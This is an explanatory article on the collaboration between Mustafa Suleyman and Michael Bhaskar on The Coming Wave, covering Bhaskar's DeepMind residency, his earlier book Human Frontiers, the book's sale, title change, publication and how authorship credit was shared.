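# How Michael Bhaskar and Mustafa Suleyman came to write The Coming Wave

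## Who are the two authors, and what was Bhaskar doing at DeepMind?

*The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023, is a non-fiction book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, which involves designing new organisms or redesigning existing biological systems. It is credited to Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, "with" Michael Bhaskar, a British writer and publisher. They argue that both technologies will get cheaper and spread fast, as powerful technologies nearly always have, and that the great task is containment, the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary shut down a technology.

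The record only partly explains how Mustafa Suleyman, a technologist, and Michael Bhaskar, a publisher, came to write *The Coming Wave* together. The best clue is that Bhaskar once held a post at DeepMind, the AI company Suleyman helped found.

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and he became DeepMind's head of applied AI, responsible for getting its research into Google's products. One such project recommended settings for the cooling plant in Google's data centres and cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. He also launched DeepMind Health, which built software for Britain's National Health Service, and set up a unit to study AI's effects on society. In December 2019 he announced that he was moving to Google, where he became a vice president working on AI products and policy. He left in January 2022, co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI that March,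 and has run Microsoft AI since March 2024.

Bhaskar read English at Oxford and worked as a digital publisher, an economics researcher and a book reviewer, according to gspeakers' *Michael Bhaskar keynote speaker*, a speakers' bureau profile that also credits him with producing the first ebooks on the iPhone. He co-founded Canelo, a digital publishing company. His first book, *The Content Machine* (2013), is an academic theory of what publishers do, from the printing press to the internet. *Curation* (2016), written for business readers, is about the value of selecting things when there are too many of them. Neither book is about AI. AI has a large part in *Human Frontiers* (2021), which is about why big new ideas may be becoming scarcer. His DeepMind post came between *Curation* and *Human Frontiers*.

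### The residency

Nearly everything published about the post is contained in one sentence. On its author page, Headline's *Michael Bhaskar*, the publisher describes him as a "consultant Writer in Residence" at DeepMind between 2017 and 2019. The New Zealand arm of Hachette, the group that Headline belongs to, has the identical sentence on Hachette's *Michael Bhaskar*, as do a bookseller's page, Abbey's' *Human Frontiers*, and the notes to a podcast episode, FUTURES Podcast's *Frontiers of Human Knowledge w/ Michael Bhaskar*.

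All these copies count as a single source. Publishers normally get an author's biography from the author, and the wording matches down to the description of DeepMind as the world's leading AI research lab. Bhaskar, or somebody acting for him, probably supplied the text. That is no reason to disbelieve it, since he is well placed to know and nobody seems to have disputed it.

No DeepMind page naming Bhaskar has turned up, nor has any account of what a writer in residence did there. He might have written for the company, edited other people's writing, advised on how to explain research to the public, or just worked on a book there.

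An older biography on a bookseller's site, Thuprai's *Michael Bhaskar*, describes him in the present tense as Writer in Residence, which suggests that he used the title while he held the post. It also lists him as a Fellow of the Royal Society of Arts. *Michael Bhaskar Talks etc*, an unsigned list of engagements that looks like his own, dates that fellowship to November 2017, so the biography must be later than that. The present tense is weak evidence, though, because biographies can stay in use after they are out of date. The gspeakers profile is recent enough to include his current job in strategy and communications at Microsoft AI, but it still says he is "currently" a visiting researcher at Oxford Brookes University, an appointment that Headline puts in the past.

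Bhaskar himself is a better source than any of these. In a long interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Bhaskar on Big Ideas and the Great Stagnation*, he says he has "personal experience" of DeepMind. He likens it to Bell Labs, the research arm of the old American telephone monopoly, where the transistor and information theory came from. He admires the combination of many people with doctorates, a lot of freedom, and a very distant goal. He speaks as someone who has been inside DeepMind and liked it, but he doesn't describe his own duties.

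The word "consultant" suggests that Bhaskar's job was less than full-time, and so does his list of talks. It includes Moscow, Ekaterinburg and Kazan on three consecutive days in September 2017, Guadalajara that November, and Cartagena, Shanghai and Seoul during 2018. He almost always spoke on publishing or curation. He gave two talks at Google venues in London during the residency years, one about *Curation* in Google's own series of talks in June 2017 and the other at a 2019 conference. We can't learn much about DeepMind from either, and the list includes no talks at DeepMind.

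The list of Bhaskar's talks does show a change of subject. None of the titles before 2019 mentions AI. That February he gave a talk called "Will machines take all the writing jobs?", and in May he spoke in Thessaloniki on curation, AI and the future of publishing. By the autumn of 2023, when *The Coming Wave* had just come out, every talk on the list was about AI. The change came during his residency, but titles are a rough guide to what a person is thinking, and conference organisers were also becoming interested in AI at about the same time.

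The official website of *The Coming Wave* has a single line on Bhaskar, describing him as a writer and publisher based in the UK and giving the titles of three books. It mentions neither DeepMind nor Canelo, and the line's brevity is enough to explain both omissions.

Suleyman was at DeepMind from its founding until he moved to Google at the end of 2019, so the two men overlapped there for all or nearly all of Bhaskar's time. No source found so far confirms that they met there or identifies who first proposed a book. It may well be that they met at the company and that the book grew out of it, but it is also possible that they already knew each other and that this brought Bhaskar to DeepMind.

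The first public link between them came afterwards, when Suleyman endorsed *Human Frontiers*. Little, Brown, the book's British publisher, printed an endorsement in which he calls it a "must-read book" and signs as co-founder of DeepMind and Google VP, a post he left in January 2022. Abbey's has a different version of the same endorsement. The endorsement shows that Suleyman knew of Bhaskar's work before the joint book existed, but not that they were close. Publishers often ask strangers for endorsements, and the economist Tyler Cowen and the science writer Matt Ridley also endorsed this book.

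### What Bhaskar argued in *Human Frontiers*

In *Human Frontiers*, Bhaskar asks why the flow of world-changing ideas seems to have slowed. He calls an idea big if it moves the limit of what people can do or know. In a condensed version of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-summary service, he suggests a rough way to find such ideas, which is to estimate the impact of every patent and take the top 1 or 5%. He adds that big ideas also have a psychological effect, in that they shock people, as natural selection did.

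Bhaskar told the podcast Hear This Idea that an idea goes through three stages. Somebody conceives it, usually by combining older ideas, then somebody executes it by writing the paper or building the prototype, and finally it gains "purchase", meaning wide adoption. An idea that stalls at any stage never becomes a big one. Nuclear power is his example of an idea that moved through all three quickly. Rutherford's work on the structure of the atom came in 1911, the idea of a chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb test in 1945, and power stations were feeding the grid by the mid-1950s. Nuclear fusion is the counterexample, because physicists have understood the principle for decades but forecasts have long put a working power plant thirty years away.

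His strongest evidence for a slowdown comes from economics. Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied how much research it takes to sustain a constant rate of progress. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had continued, but it needed about 18 times as much research effort as it once did. They found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine. Bhaskar adds that patent offices are not creating new classes of patent any faster than before, though we would expect them to if wholly new kinds of invention were becoming more common.

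Bhaskar sorts the causes into two groups. The first concerns knowledge itself. People find the easier ideas first (Jones compares this to a lake where the easy fish have already been caught), and each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier, then works on a narrower part of it. The second concerns the society around research. Companies want quick, safe returns, and universities hire on citations, though work on established subjects is cited more. People also tolerate failure less. Roughly the first fifteen people to receive a liver transplant died, Bhaskar says, and a trial today would be stopped long before that many deaths.

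The interviewers found a couple of weaknesses in the argument. One cause of stagnation, according to Bhaskar, is that inventors capture only a small share of the value of their ideas. One of the hosts objected that this was just as true a century ago, and asked how it could explain a slowdown. Bhaskar answered that businesses and universities used to be freer to ignore returns, and now have to justify themselves against narrow measures. This is plausible, but he offers it more as an impression than as a finding. They also disagreed about whether the human mind has hard limits, as Bhaskar thinks it plainly does. His host sided with the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks it has none, and Bhaskar admitted that he didn't hold his view very strongly.

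The cultural half of the argument is looser still. Bhaskar thinks music, novels and philosophy no longer have revolutions, and asks what piece of music could now cause a riot as Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring* did in Paris. It's a good question, but audiences may have become harder to shock. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly, reviewing *Human Frontiers* (2021), was unpersuaded by the argument as a whole, and called the book "uneven" and its execution "meandering and alarmist".

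Bhaskar does not think the stagnation is permanent, and he cites DeepMind's work as evidence. He says the company had "effectively solved" the protein folding problem, the fifty-year-old puzzle of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. To him, this proved that a new tool could get past a barrier that had stopped unaided people. He also describes a system that processed about three million materials science papers, more than any person has time to read, and predicted new materials from them. AI is foremost among the new tools he lists, which also include synthetic biology and the gene-editing method CRISPR. With these tools, and with far more countries now able to do research at the frontier, he sees the makings of a "Great Acceleration".

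Bhaskar does not mention Suleyman in either the summary or the interview. The acknowledgements of *Human Frontiers* might show whether Suleyman had any part in the book, but none of these accounts of it quotes them.

### From too few ideas to dangerous ones

AI and synthetic biology are also the two technologies at the centre of *The Coming Wave*. *Human Frontiers* presents them as the way out of stagnation, but in the later book Bhaskar and Suleyman worry that the technologies will spread to everyone. When they summarised the book for the same club, they described two bad outcomes: a surveillance state that stamps out the risk along with freedom and progress, or a catastrophe that follows from letting development run.

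Bhaskar had seen the gap in his own argument. When asked on Hear This Idea whether faster progress is good if it also brings dangerous technologies sooner, he said that the question had been at the back of his mind throughout, and that nuclear weapons were a big idea too. On balance he still wanted more big ideas, because he believes that stagnant civilisations eventually collapse. How to manage the dangerous ideas was a separate problem, and he said that in the book he "just didn't even really go there".

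At the start of the same interview, Bhaskar described a project in its very early stages, on governing technology so as to avoid bad outcomes in the long run. He was annoyed by the claim that because "we" created technology, "we" can control it. He said humanity is full of people with different incentives who work against one another, so somebody would first have to build a "we" capable of acting. That is very close to the problem of containment. He referred to DeepMind's collaboration with mathematicians, published in December 2021, as a few weeks old, which dates the interview to around the turn of 2022, just as Suleyman was leaving Google.

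Bhaskar didn't name Suleyman or a book in the interview. The project may have been *The Coming Wave* in its first weeks, or something of his own that later became part of the joint book. If it was already the joint book, we can't tell from the interview which man had the idea.

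## How did the book get from an idea to publication in 2023?

*The Coming Wave* opens with an account of its origins that doesn't include Bhaskar. Chapter 1, written in Suleyman's voice, traces the argument to two meetings, one about AI and the other about biology.

### Two meetings

As Bhaskar and Suleyman tell it, the first meeting came a few years after DeepMind's founding in 2010. Suleyman presented slides on the long-term economic and social effects of AI to a dozen founders, chief executives and technologists in a boardroom on the American West Coast. He warned them about invasions of privacy, misinformation, new cyberweapons and job losses. He argued that machines had always displaced labour in steps, first doing particular tasks more efficiently, then making whole roles redundant, and finally shrinking entire industries. AI would do this to "intellectual manual labor" long before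 robots replaced physical work, he said, and it might take the newly created jobs as well. His last slide was a still from *The Simpsons* of townspeople with clubs and torches, and he told the room that the pitchforks were coming for the makers of technology.

Suleyman got "blank stares". People asked why the economic indicators showed no sign of this, and said that AI would create new demand and therefore new jobs. The question about indicators was reasonable, but he was talking about the next few decades, and current figures could not have shown whether he was right.

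The second meeting was a seminar on technology risks at a well-known university, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than twenty years' experience showed how fast the price of DNA synthesizers was falling. These machines print strands of DNA, and one small enough for a bench in a garage cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. The professor argued that somebody could soon use one to make a pathogen more lethal and more transmissible than anything in nature, and that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. The others protested that such diseases must be hard to create, and that surely someone could lock down the databases or secure the hardware. Suleyman kept quiet. He went out for dinner with the group that evening and chatted as normal, but he recalled that the talk "gnawed at me for months afterward".

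Suleyman calls the reaction in both rooms pessimism aversion, the tendency to look away from dark possibilities for fear of facing them, and he gives confronting this tendency as one of his reasons for the book. The idea is useful but a little too convenient, because it lets an author treat disagreement as a sign of fear. The objection that a dangerous pathogen is difficult to make is a technical one, and chapter 1 reports it without answering it. Suleyman does say he would like nothing more than to be proven wrong.

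He also says he has made this argument many times over the last decade "behind closed doors", and that it is time to make it in public. The dates fit, since the slides would be about ten years old by 2023. But he admits he was stuck in pessimism aversion himself "for too long", and he said nothing at the seminar, so he may have given private warnings less consistently than he implies. He doesn't name the university or anyone who attended the meetings, and nobody else who was there seems to have described them.

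He also doesn't say when he decided to write a book. The slides came before Bhaskar's DeepMind residency began in 2017, so if Suleyman's memory is right, the AI half of the argument is older than any known connection between the two men.

### The sale

The publishing trade first heard of the book as *Containment Is Not Possible: How Technology Fails and What We Should Do About It*. The Bookseller, the British trade magazine, reported that Stuart Williams, publishing director of The Bodley Head, had bought the UK rights from Sophie Lambert of C&W, a London literary agency. He bought them in a pre-empt, an offer that the seller accepts before other publishers can bid. Tina Bennett of Bennett Literary sold the US rights to David Drake and Paul Whitlatch at Crown in an "exclusive deal", which presumably means she offered the book to nobody else, so it seems neither agent held an auction. The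 Bodley Head and Crown both belong to Penguin Random House. The magazine gave no price.

The announcement almost certainly came between March 2022, when Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI, and January 2023, when the authors dropped an earlier title. The Bookseller calls him Inflection's chief executive and uses that title. The sale could be earlier, because publishers often wait before announcing a deal. Around the turn of 2022, Bhaskar had described a project on governing technology as in its very early stages. If that project was this book, it had two contracts within about a year at most.

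The Bodley Head planned to publish in October 2023. It promised a "landmark warning" that people would have to look beyond regulation, towards "more radical defensive measures", to live alongside the new technologies. Its announcement named only Suleyman as the author, but this is weak evidence about whether Bhaskar was involved, since the publisher had good reason to emphasise a co-founder of DeepMind.

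Lambert's role is a better but inconclusive clue. *Ms. Sophie Lambert*, her entry in QueryTracker's directory for writers looking for agents, lists Bhaskar among her "current & past" clients. If she was already his agent, he was probably part of the project when she sold it, and he may have brought Suleyman to her. But the directory gives no dates, and she could have taken Bhaskar on because of this book. American agents also commonly use a British colleague to sell UK rights, so Bennett may have brought her in. The acknowledgements in Bhaskar's earlier books might show whether she already represented him, if he thanks an agent there.

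### The change of title

Bhaskar explained the old title in an interview for Schroders, the investment company that sponsors a business book prize with the Financial Times. He said the book had kept it "until January of this year". One interviewer described ChatGPT as just over a year old, and another mentioned the AI summit at Bletchley Park, so the interview took place near the end of 2023.

Bhaskar called the title "a provocation", meant to highlight how difficult containment will be. People have contained very few technologies. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious case, and he finds even that record frightening. AI is even harder to contain because it is software that can cross the world instantly, and because if one country holds back, another will carry on. Still, he said containment has to be possible if we are to have any optimism as a species. He took some encouragement from the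 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals.

He did not say who wanted a new title, or why. Anyone who believed the old one, "Containment Is Not Possible", would have had little reason to read the ten steps toward containment at the end of the book. The authors kept it as the title of chapter 1 and answered it with chapter 13, "Containment Must Be Possible". In the last two sentences of chapter 1, they write that containment is not possible "on the face of it", but that for everyone's sake it must be. Kirkus Reviews quoted those two sentences as Suleyman's conclusion.

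The phrase "coming wave" was already in Suleyman's statement for the announcement. He said that if containing "this coming wave of new technologies" is not possible, the consequences for our species "are dire". Chapter 1 uses the slightly milder "dramatic, potentially dire". Some of the old subtitle also survives in the book. Suleyman calls it a book "about confronting failure", and distinguishes a technology that doesn't work, like an engine that won't start, from one that works but damages lives or leaves a society ungovernable. The third part is titled "States of Failure".

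The publishers' description of the book changed more than its title did. The earlier description survives on the page for *Containment Is Not Possible* on Hardcover, a site where readers catalogue their books. It begins with three threats: a deadly virus made on a $20,000 desktop DNA synthesizer, a fake video of an American president on the eve of an election, and terrorists stockpiling autonomous weapons. Its list of new technologies puts synthetic biology ahead of AI. Penguin's description of the audiobook begins instead with everyday life among AIs that run businesses and government services, and it mentions robot assistants and abundant energy alongside engineered pathogens. It also warns that governments "sleepwalk into disaster", but it makes the book sound less frightening and more clearly about AI. The arrival of ChatGPT is the most likely reason for the new emphasis on AI.

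### Writing while AI sped up

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, within about two months of the title change. It released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023, less than six months before publication. Bhaskar and Suleyman describe the pace of progress "over the writing of this book" as breathtaking, with new models and products appearing every week and sometimes every day. In the same chapter, Suleyman predicts that AI will reach human-level performance on a very wide range of tasks within three years, or by about 2026.

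"We were watching all of this as we were writing the book," Bhaskar told Schroders. GPT-4 surprised him by doing things people had said a language model could never do, such as spatial reasoning. He said everyone is stunned for "about 5 minutes" and then finds something else that AI can't do.

The politics surprised him more. Two years earlier, he said, he would not have believed that President Biden would be signing executive orders on AI, or that governments and technology companies from around the world would attend a summit about it. This was good news for the authors' cause but slightly awkward for their opening chapter, where both of Suleyman's stories are about people who refuse to listen. Suleyman concedes there that the discussion has changed "to some extent" since his presentations. He still complains that people in technology and politics seem to agree but don't act, and that hardly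 anyone talks about containment specifically. This complaint is fair, but it is narrower than the two stories lead the reader to expect.

It's hard to tell how much Suleyman and Bhaskar revised the book in response to the new models. The first page of chapter 1 has a typesetter's stamp with the ISBN of Crown's hardback and the date 7/11/23, which is 11 July in American order. So the typesetters were still producing pages about eight weeks before publication. The Publishers Weekly review came out three days after that date, so its reviewer must have read an earlier version. Late changes were possible, but we can't tell from the stamp whether anyone made large ones.

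The prologue may be one of the later additions. An AI wrote its page or so of text in answer to a question about what the coming wave of technology means for humanity. The authors then say that the rest of the book is not by an AI, "although it soon could be". They don't name the model. ChatGPT had made text like this very easy to get, although earlier models could have produced it too.

Bhaskar and Suleyman also limited how far ahead they looked. Bhaskar said they were "quite careful" to stop short of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They focused on what they call artificial capable intelligence (ACI), which can carry out a wide range of complex tasks but is not yet fully general. This was probably sensible for a book that would take months to print and sell, since readers could compare ACI with products they already used.

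### Publication and afterwards

The book came out in September 2023, a month earlier than The Bodley Head had planned. The Portobello Bookshop lists the British hardback at £25, with a publication date of 7 September, and Penguin gives the same date for the audiobook, which Suleyman reads himself. Crown's American edition is usually dated 5 September, though the Publishers Weekly review in July gave only the month and a price of $32.50. Neither publisher seems to have explained the move from October. AI was constantly in the news, which gave them a good reason not to wait, but publishers also move books for routine reasons.

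Publishers Weekly took regulation to be Suleyman's main answer, highlighting government licences for the most sophisticated AI systems and a "bulletproof off switch". But in its announcement, The Bodley Head had promised that the book would look beyond regulation. The emphasis may have shifted during the writing, or the publisher may have made the proposal sound more radical than it was. In chapter 1, Suleyman says the ten steps run from computer code and DNA up to international treaties, so regulation is only part of the plan.

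Crown's American hardback is subtitled *Technology, Power, and the Twenty-First Century's Greatest Dilemma*, while the British hardback is subtitled *AI, Power and the 21st Century's Greatest Dilemma*. The American subtitle is more accurate, because synthetic biology is one of the book's two central technologies, but "AI" was surely the better word for selling a book that autumn. The dilemma in both subtitles is between catastrophe and a surveillance state.

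According to its British publisher, the book was a Sunday Times and New York Times bestseller that September. The Economist, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Prospect and the Sunday Times chose it as a book of the year. It also reached the six-book shortlist for the 2023 business book prize that Schroders sponsors with the Financial Times, but it did not win.

Vintage, the Penguin Random House division that includes The Bodley Head, first published the book in paperback in 2024. It published another edition in 2025, the same year Crown released its own paperback. The 2025 Vintage edition has a third subtitle, *AI, Power and Our Future*, and a new afterword of about eight pages. Chapter 1 still opens on the page with the July 2023 stamp. Suleyman's forecast there still reads "within the next three years", and nothing in the chapter indicates that he was counting from 2023.

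## Who did what, and how has Bhaskar described his part?

The opening pages of the 2025 paperback credit the book in slightly different ways. The title page reads "Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar". The copyright line names both men. The Library of Congress catalogue entry, which Crown reprints, lists only Suleyman as author.

### The credits

Publishers use "with" both for a collaborator who tidied somebody's chapters and for one who wrote every page, so the word tells readers little beyond whose name comes first. In Bhaskar's own publicity, gspeakers and the MIX conference reverse the order, describing him as the author of *The Coming Wave* "with the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman".

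The copyright is better evidence. Writers normally own the copyright in their books unless a contract says otherwise, and hired writers commonly sign theirs away, but Bhaskar shares the copyright in The Coming Wave. The British publisher also asserts "the moral right of the authors", meaning the right to be named as author, which can't be sold under British law. Both lines suggest that the publishers regarded Bhaskar as an author in the legal sense. Still, a contract can give a share of the copyright to somebody who wrote very little, and co-owners don't have to hold equal shares. The sentence about moral rights is standard wording, so the publisher may have made it plural just to match the two names.

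The Library of Congress entry adds almost no information about who did what. Cataloguers usually work from what a publisher sends them before publication, so they probably took the first name on the title page. They also listed biotechnology before AI among the subjects, although the book was not marketed that way.

The publicity focuses mostly on Suleyman. The book's official website describes it as a new book "from AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman" and says that he establishes the containment problem in it. Penguin's audiobook page lists Suleyman as the narrator and as the only person under "About the author". The publishers evidently thought his name would sell copies. As a co-founder of DeepMind, he would have had top billing on a book about AI however the two men had divided the work.

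### The voice

Suleyman narrates *The Coming Wave* in the first person. In chapter 1, he remembers starting DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in an office overlooking Russell Square in London. He also remembers installing the Netscape browser on a Packard Bell computer as a young teenager. Only Suleyman could have supplied these memories, but he could have told them to Bhaskar, who then wrote them down, as happens with many memoirs. The narrator also says, "I've written it in a spirit of openness and inquiry". Taken literally, this means that Suleyman wrote the book, but such phrasing is hard to avoid in a book with a single narrator.

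The choice of narrator also hides Bhaskar's contributions. If he came up with an argument or found a historical example, readers would still see it as something "I" think or know.

Counting the book's pronouns doesn't show who wrote what either. In chapter 1, "we outline ten steps" towards containment. But *The Coming Wave(2023)*, a selection of passages that a reader posted online under the name esse (2025), includes a line from near the end of the book, "I outline ten areas of focus", which refers to the same ten. "We" often means the author and the reader looking at something together, and in the passages about DeepMind it means the company's founders.

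Bhaskar and Suleyman say explicitly that an AI wrote the prologue, but they are vague about how they divided the rest of the book.

The acknowledgements are the natural place to look for who did what. They fill at most two pages of the 2025 paperback (295–296), and no published quotation from them about the collaboration has turned up. No remark by Suleyman about working with Bhaskar has turned up either. The lack of his account is the biggest gap in the evidence, because a sentence or two from him could outweigh everything on the copyright page.

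Reviewers drew different conclusions from the same title page. A review published by the US Air Force's Air University prints the "with" credit in full, but its first sentence describes the book as "by Mustafa Suleyman". Khansa Qureshi's review of December 2023 attributes the arguments to both men, with the phrases "the authors argue" and "both are of the view". Neither reviewer seems to have had inside knowledge.

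Some of the praise and criticism directed at Suleyman may belong partly to Bhaskar. In a December 2024 review that esse also reproduces, Bill Gates says the book stands apart partly because of Suleyman's "deep understanding of scientific history". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, whose Washington Post review is on the same page, was impressed by how much Suleyman draws on the past. The history is where we would most expect Bhaskar to have contributed, since he had just published *Human Frontiers*, which is full of the history of inventions. Giansiracusa also calls it "particularly egregious" that Suleyman left out a group of women who had warned about AI for years, but we don't know which of the two men chose whom to cite.

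### What Bhaskar said to Schroders

Bhaskar gave his fullest account of the book in an interview with Schroders around the end of 2023. The presenter calls him "one of the authors" and Suleyman the "other author". Peter Harrison, then the company's chief executive, introduces Bhaskar as co-author, and Bhaskar himself calls Suleyman "my co-author".

He also says "we" about the research. While discussing economic growth, he mentions a calculation that "we researched in the book". He says the world economy would still reach roughly $300 trillion if it grew only about a third as much in the next fifty years as in the last fifty. He doesn't say who did this piece of research, but he may well have done it himself, since growth and stagnation were already his subjects.

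He says "we" about editorial decisions too. Nils Rode, an investment chief at Schroders, asked how new technology could put power in the hands of individuals and also concentrate it. Bhaskar replied that this was a contradiction and that "we always sort of want to be open about this". He said that only five or ten organisations could build a leading AI model from scratch, yet within months other people would recreate it and release it for anyone to use. He also says "we" were careful about the decision to stop short of superintelligence. He adds that they did suggest the coming wave might be followed by nanotechnology, which would let people build with matter at the level of atoms.

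Bhaskar knows why things are in the book and defends them without notes, so he sounds like someone who did more than polish the prose. However, a good ghostwriter would also know the reasons after hearing them for many months.

One of Bhaskar's remarks comes closer to describing the actual writing. He says that letting everybody code their own ethics into AI would be dangerous, because terrorists don't wake up thinking that they are bad people. He introduces this point as "One thing that I didn't really go into the book that we discussed". Taken literally, this means that the two men discussed the point and Bhaskar then decided what to write, but the transcript is too rough to rely on for the word "I". It misspells Bhaskar's name and renders Moore's law as "mall's law" and, presumably, "brains in vats" as "brains and facts". He may have said only that the point "didn't really go into the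 book", without the "I".

Elsewhere Bhaskar takes care to speak only for himself. When Harrison asks if he is an optimist or a pessimist, he says "I truly vacillate" and "I don't speak for my co-author", though he guesses that Suleyman vacillates as well. He then says he is more optimistic than not, with serious caveats, because he would worry about where society was heading without these technologies. Suleyman similarly calls himself an optimist "by default" in the book.

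Rode had noticed that the book's mood changes "from one chapter to the next", but Bhaskar didn't take up the remark. The book is about a dilemma, which explains the changes more simply than the idea that one man wrote the hopeful chapters and the other the grim ones, since either could have written both.

Bhaskar also says he "certainly always thought" that people who talk only about AI are missing a huge amount of what is going on. He points to biology, where machine learning is starting to make sense of things as intricate as the immune system, and to robots, which have long been able to build cars but would crush an egg if they picked it up. This might suggest that he pressed for the wider scope, but Suleyman writes in chapter 1 that he too has "long worried" about where technology as a whole was heading. Each man describes the book's breadth as something he had always wanted, and nobody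 has said who persuaded whom, if either needed persuading.

The last question was whether DeepMind could have stayed a British-driven business if it had been able to raise the money at home. Bhaskar said he could comment only as "an observer", and thought the answer was probably no because most of the capital and computing power is in America. He didn't mention his residency at the company, though he had told Hear This Idea about two years earlier that he had personal experience of the place. Perhaps he meant only that he had no part in DeepMind's finances. He missed an obvious chance to say how he and Suleyman came to work together, and the hosts didn't ask about that or about who drafted what.

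### An idea they shared

Artificial capable intelligence is the best example of the two men working on an idea together. Bhaskar told Schroders it was something "Mustafa and I have really discussed a lot when writing the book".

Bhaskar explains artificial capable intelligence (ACI) as a missing rung on a ladder. At the bottom is machine learning, the method behind most current AI. Above it are the systems of the day, which for him meant GPT-4. Near the top is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do everything a human can do, and above that is superintelligence. He says people argued endlessly about today's AI and about AGI but paid little attention to the stage between them, which is ACI. He expected the work of lawyers and financial advisers to be among its first uses, and pointed out that both professions are good at protecting their position.

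The Coming Wave presents artificial capable intelligence (ACI) as the narrator's idea. In a passage that esse copied out from chapter 4, the narrator writes, "I think of this as 'artificial capable intelligence'", and places ACI at the point where an AI can achieve complex goals with minimal oversight. The authors call their test for reaching that point the Modern Turing Test. While Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, the new one requires an AI to make a million dollars on the internet on its own.

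The book credits the concept to "I", while Bhaskar credits it to "Mustafa and I" in the interview. These accounts don't conflict, since Suleyman could have thought of the name and then worked out the meaning with Bhaskar. But the book's use of "I" is little evidence of where an idea came from.

Bhaskar also sounds as if he is explaining the idea in his own way in the interview. In the glossary, he and Suleyman define AGI as beating the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, but in the interview he asks only that it match the standard of a human. That is a large difference, and it affects how wide a gap ACI has to fill, though he may just have been speaking loosely.

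### The summary in both names

The summary for the Next Big Idea Club is the only joint text that lists Bhaskar first, in both the byline and the biographies. He also reads the audio version. The order could be alphabetical, or the club may have put him first because he is the reader.

Here the book's "I" becomes "we". "We propose containment as the answer", the two men write, and "we have proposed a modern Turing test". Bhaskar was reading aloud and could hardly say "I" and mean Suleyman, so the change may not be a claim to joint ownership of the book's main ideas, although it looks like one and Suleyman let it go out under his name.

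The text on the club's website looks like a transcript of that recording. It has "Chap GPT" for ChatGPT, and "a natural pessimism or aversion, as we call it" where the authors must mean pessimism aversion. People and software make mistakes like these when transcribing speech. If it is a transcript, the page is mainly evidence of what Bhaskar said aloud, and we can't tell whether Suleyman had any part in preparing it.

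The summary's second sentence lists the discovery of fire, the invention of the wheel and "the harnessing of electricity" as moments that transformed civilisation. The AI-written prologue has the same three examples, in the same order and nearly the same words. Whoever wrote the summary evidently reused the book's text, including the one page that neither man wrote. This is a reason to doubt that comparing styles could identify Bhaskar's sentences.

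The summary ends with the ten steps, which Suleyman and Bhaskar picture as concentric layers. The first is safety measures inside the technology, followed by audits of how it works. Next come choke points, places in the supply chain where governments could gain some time, and then builders who take responsibility and companies with better incentives. Regulation, treaties, a more cautious culture and public campaigns make up the outer layers, and the last step is to make all the others fit together. Bhaskar gave Schroders a looser version of the same plan, calling containment "a puzzle with all these different pieces" and ruling out a global pause in AI development. He clearly knew the plan well enough to argue for it alone, whoever first drew it up.

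### Ghostwriter, junior partner or equal?

Bhaskar was not strictly a ghostwriter. Ghostwriters normally stay out of public view, but his name is on the cover and the copyright page, and he promoted the book as its co-author.

The evidence is compatible, though, with a looser sense of the word, in which a professional writes most of a book for a busy expert. Bhaskar had already published three books, while this was apparently Suleyman's first. Suleyman was also starting and running Inflection AI for much of the time they were writing. Bhaskar very likely drafted a good deal of it, but this inference is based on who had the time and the practice. Some chief executives write their own books, and Suleyman had been giving versions of the book's argument for years.

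The case that Bhaskar was the junior collaborator rests mostly on the billing, the narrator and the publicity. All three reflect Suleyman's fame in the field and Bhaskar's lack of it, and would look much the same whether Bhaskar had done a tenth of the work or nine tenths. Suleyman was still senior in one sense, because the book depends on his experience of building AI and his authority to warn about it, and Bhaskar could not have published it without him. It is less clear whether Suleyman could have published it without Bhaskar.

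The remaining possibility is that they contributed equally. The joint copyright and Bhaskar's use of "we" are consistent with this but don't show it, and he never claims it. He does say he took part in the research, in the thinking about ACI and in decisions about what to leave out. That is more than most readers would assume from the "with" in his credit, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. Suleyman and his publishers could have objected if Bhaskar had exaggerated, and they had good reason to notice his account because Schroders was co-sponsoring a prize for which the book had just been shortlisted.

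### Colleagues at Microsoft

Bhaskar now works under Suleyman, in strategy and communications at Microsoft AI. According to his gspeakers profile, his job is to understand and explain the impact of AI. He leads MAI Futures, a research team that covers scenarios, spotting developments early, and "thought leadership", which usually means publishing ideas that raise a company's standing. The profile doesn't say when he joined, or whether Suleyman hired him. The biographies in the 2025 paperback give Suleyman's post at Microsoft but describe Bhaskar only as a writer and publisher in the UK, so either he had not yet started at Microsoft or his biography left the job out.

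The two are also writing a second book, provisionally titled *Humanist Superintelligence*. The Bookseller reports that The Bodley Head has bought it, and describes Bhaskar as Suleyman's "writing partner". When the magazine announced the first book, it named only Suleyman as the author. It now says that they "previously authored" *The Coming Wave*, and the publisher says that both men lay out the new book's argument. Two agents sold the first book, but Paul Whitlatch of Crown negotiated world rights to the second "directly with the authors", so Bhaskar was apparently a party to the deal from the start.

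The report probably dates from 2026 or the last weeks of 2025. In November 2025 Suleyman published an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which sets out Microsoft AI's goal of extremely advanced AI that always serves people. The book's working title very likely comes from that essay or the programme behind it. The subject is a departure for both men, who had deliberately kept superintelligence out of *The Coming Wave*.

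The clearest published description of Bhaskar's role is "writing partner", which suggests a settled arrangement in which he and Suleyman both write. The description dates from after the first book's success and refers to how they work now. They had already worked on one book together, so Bhaskar may have a larger share in the second than he had in the first.

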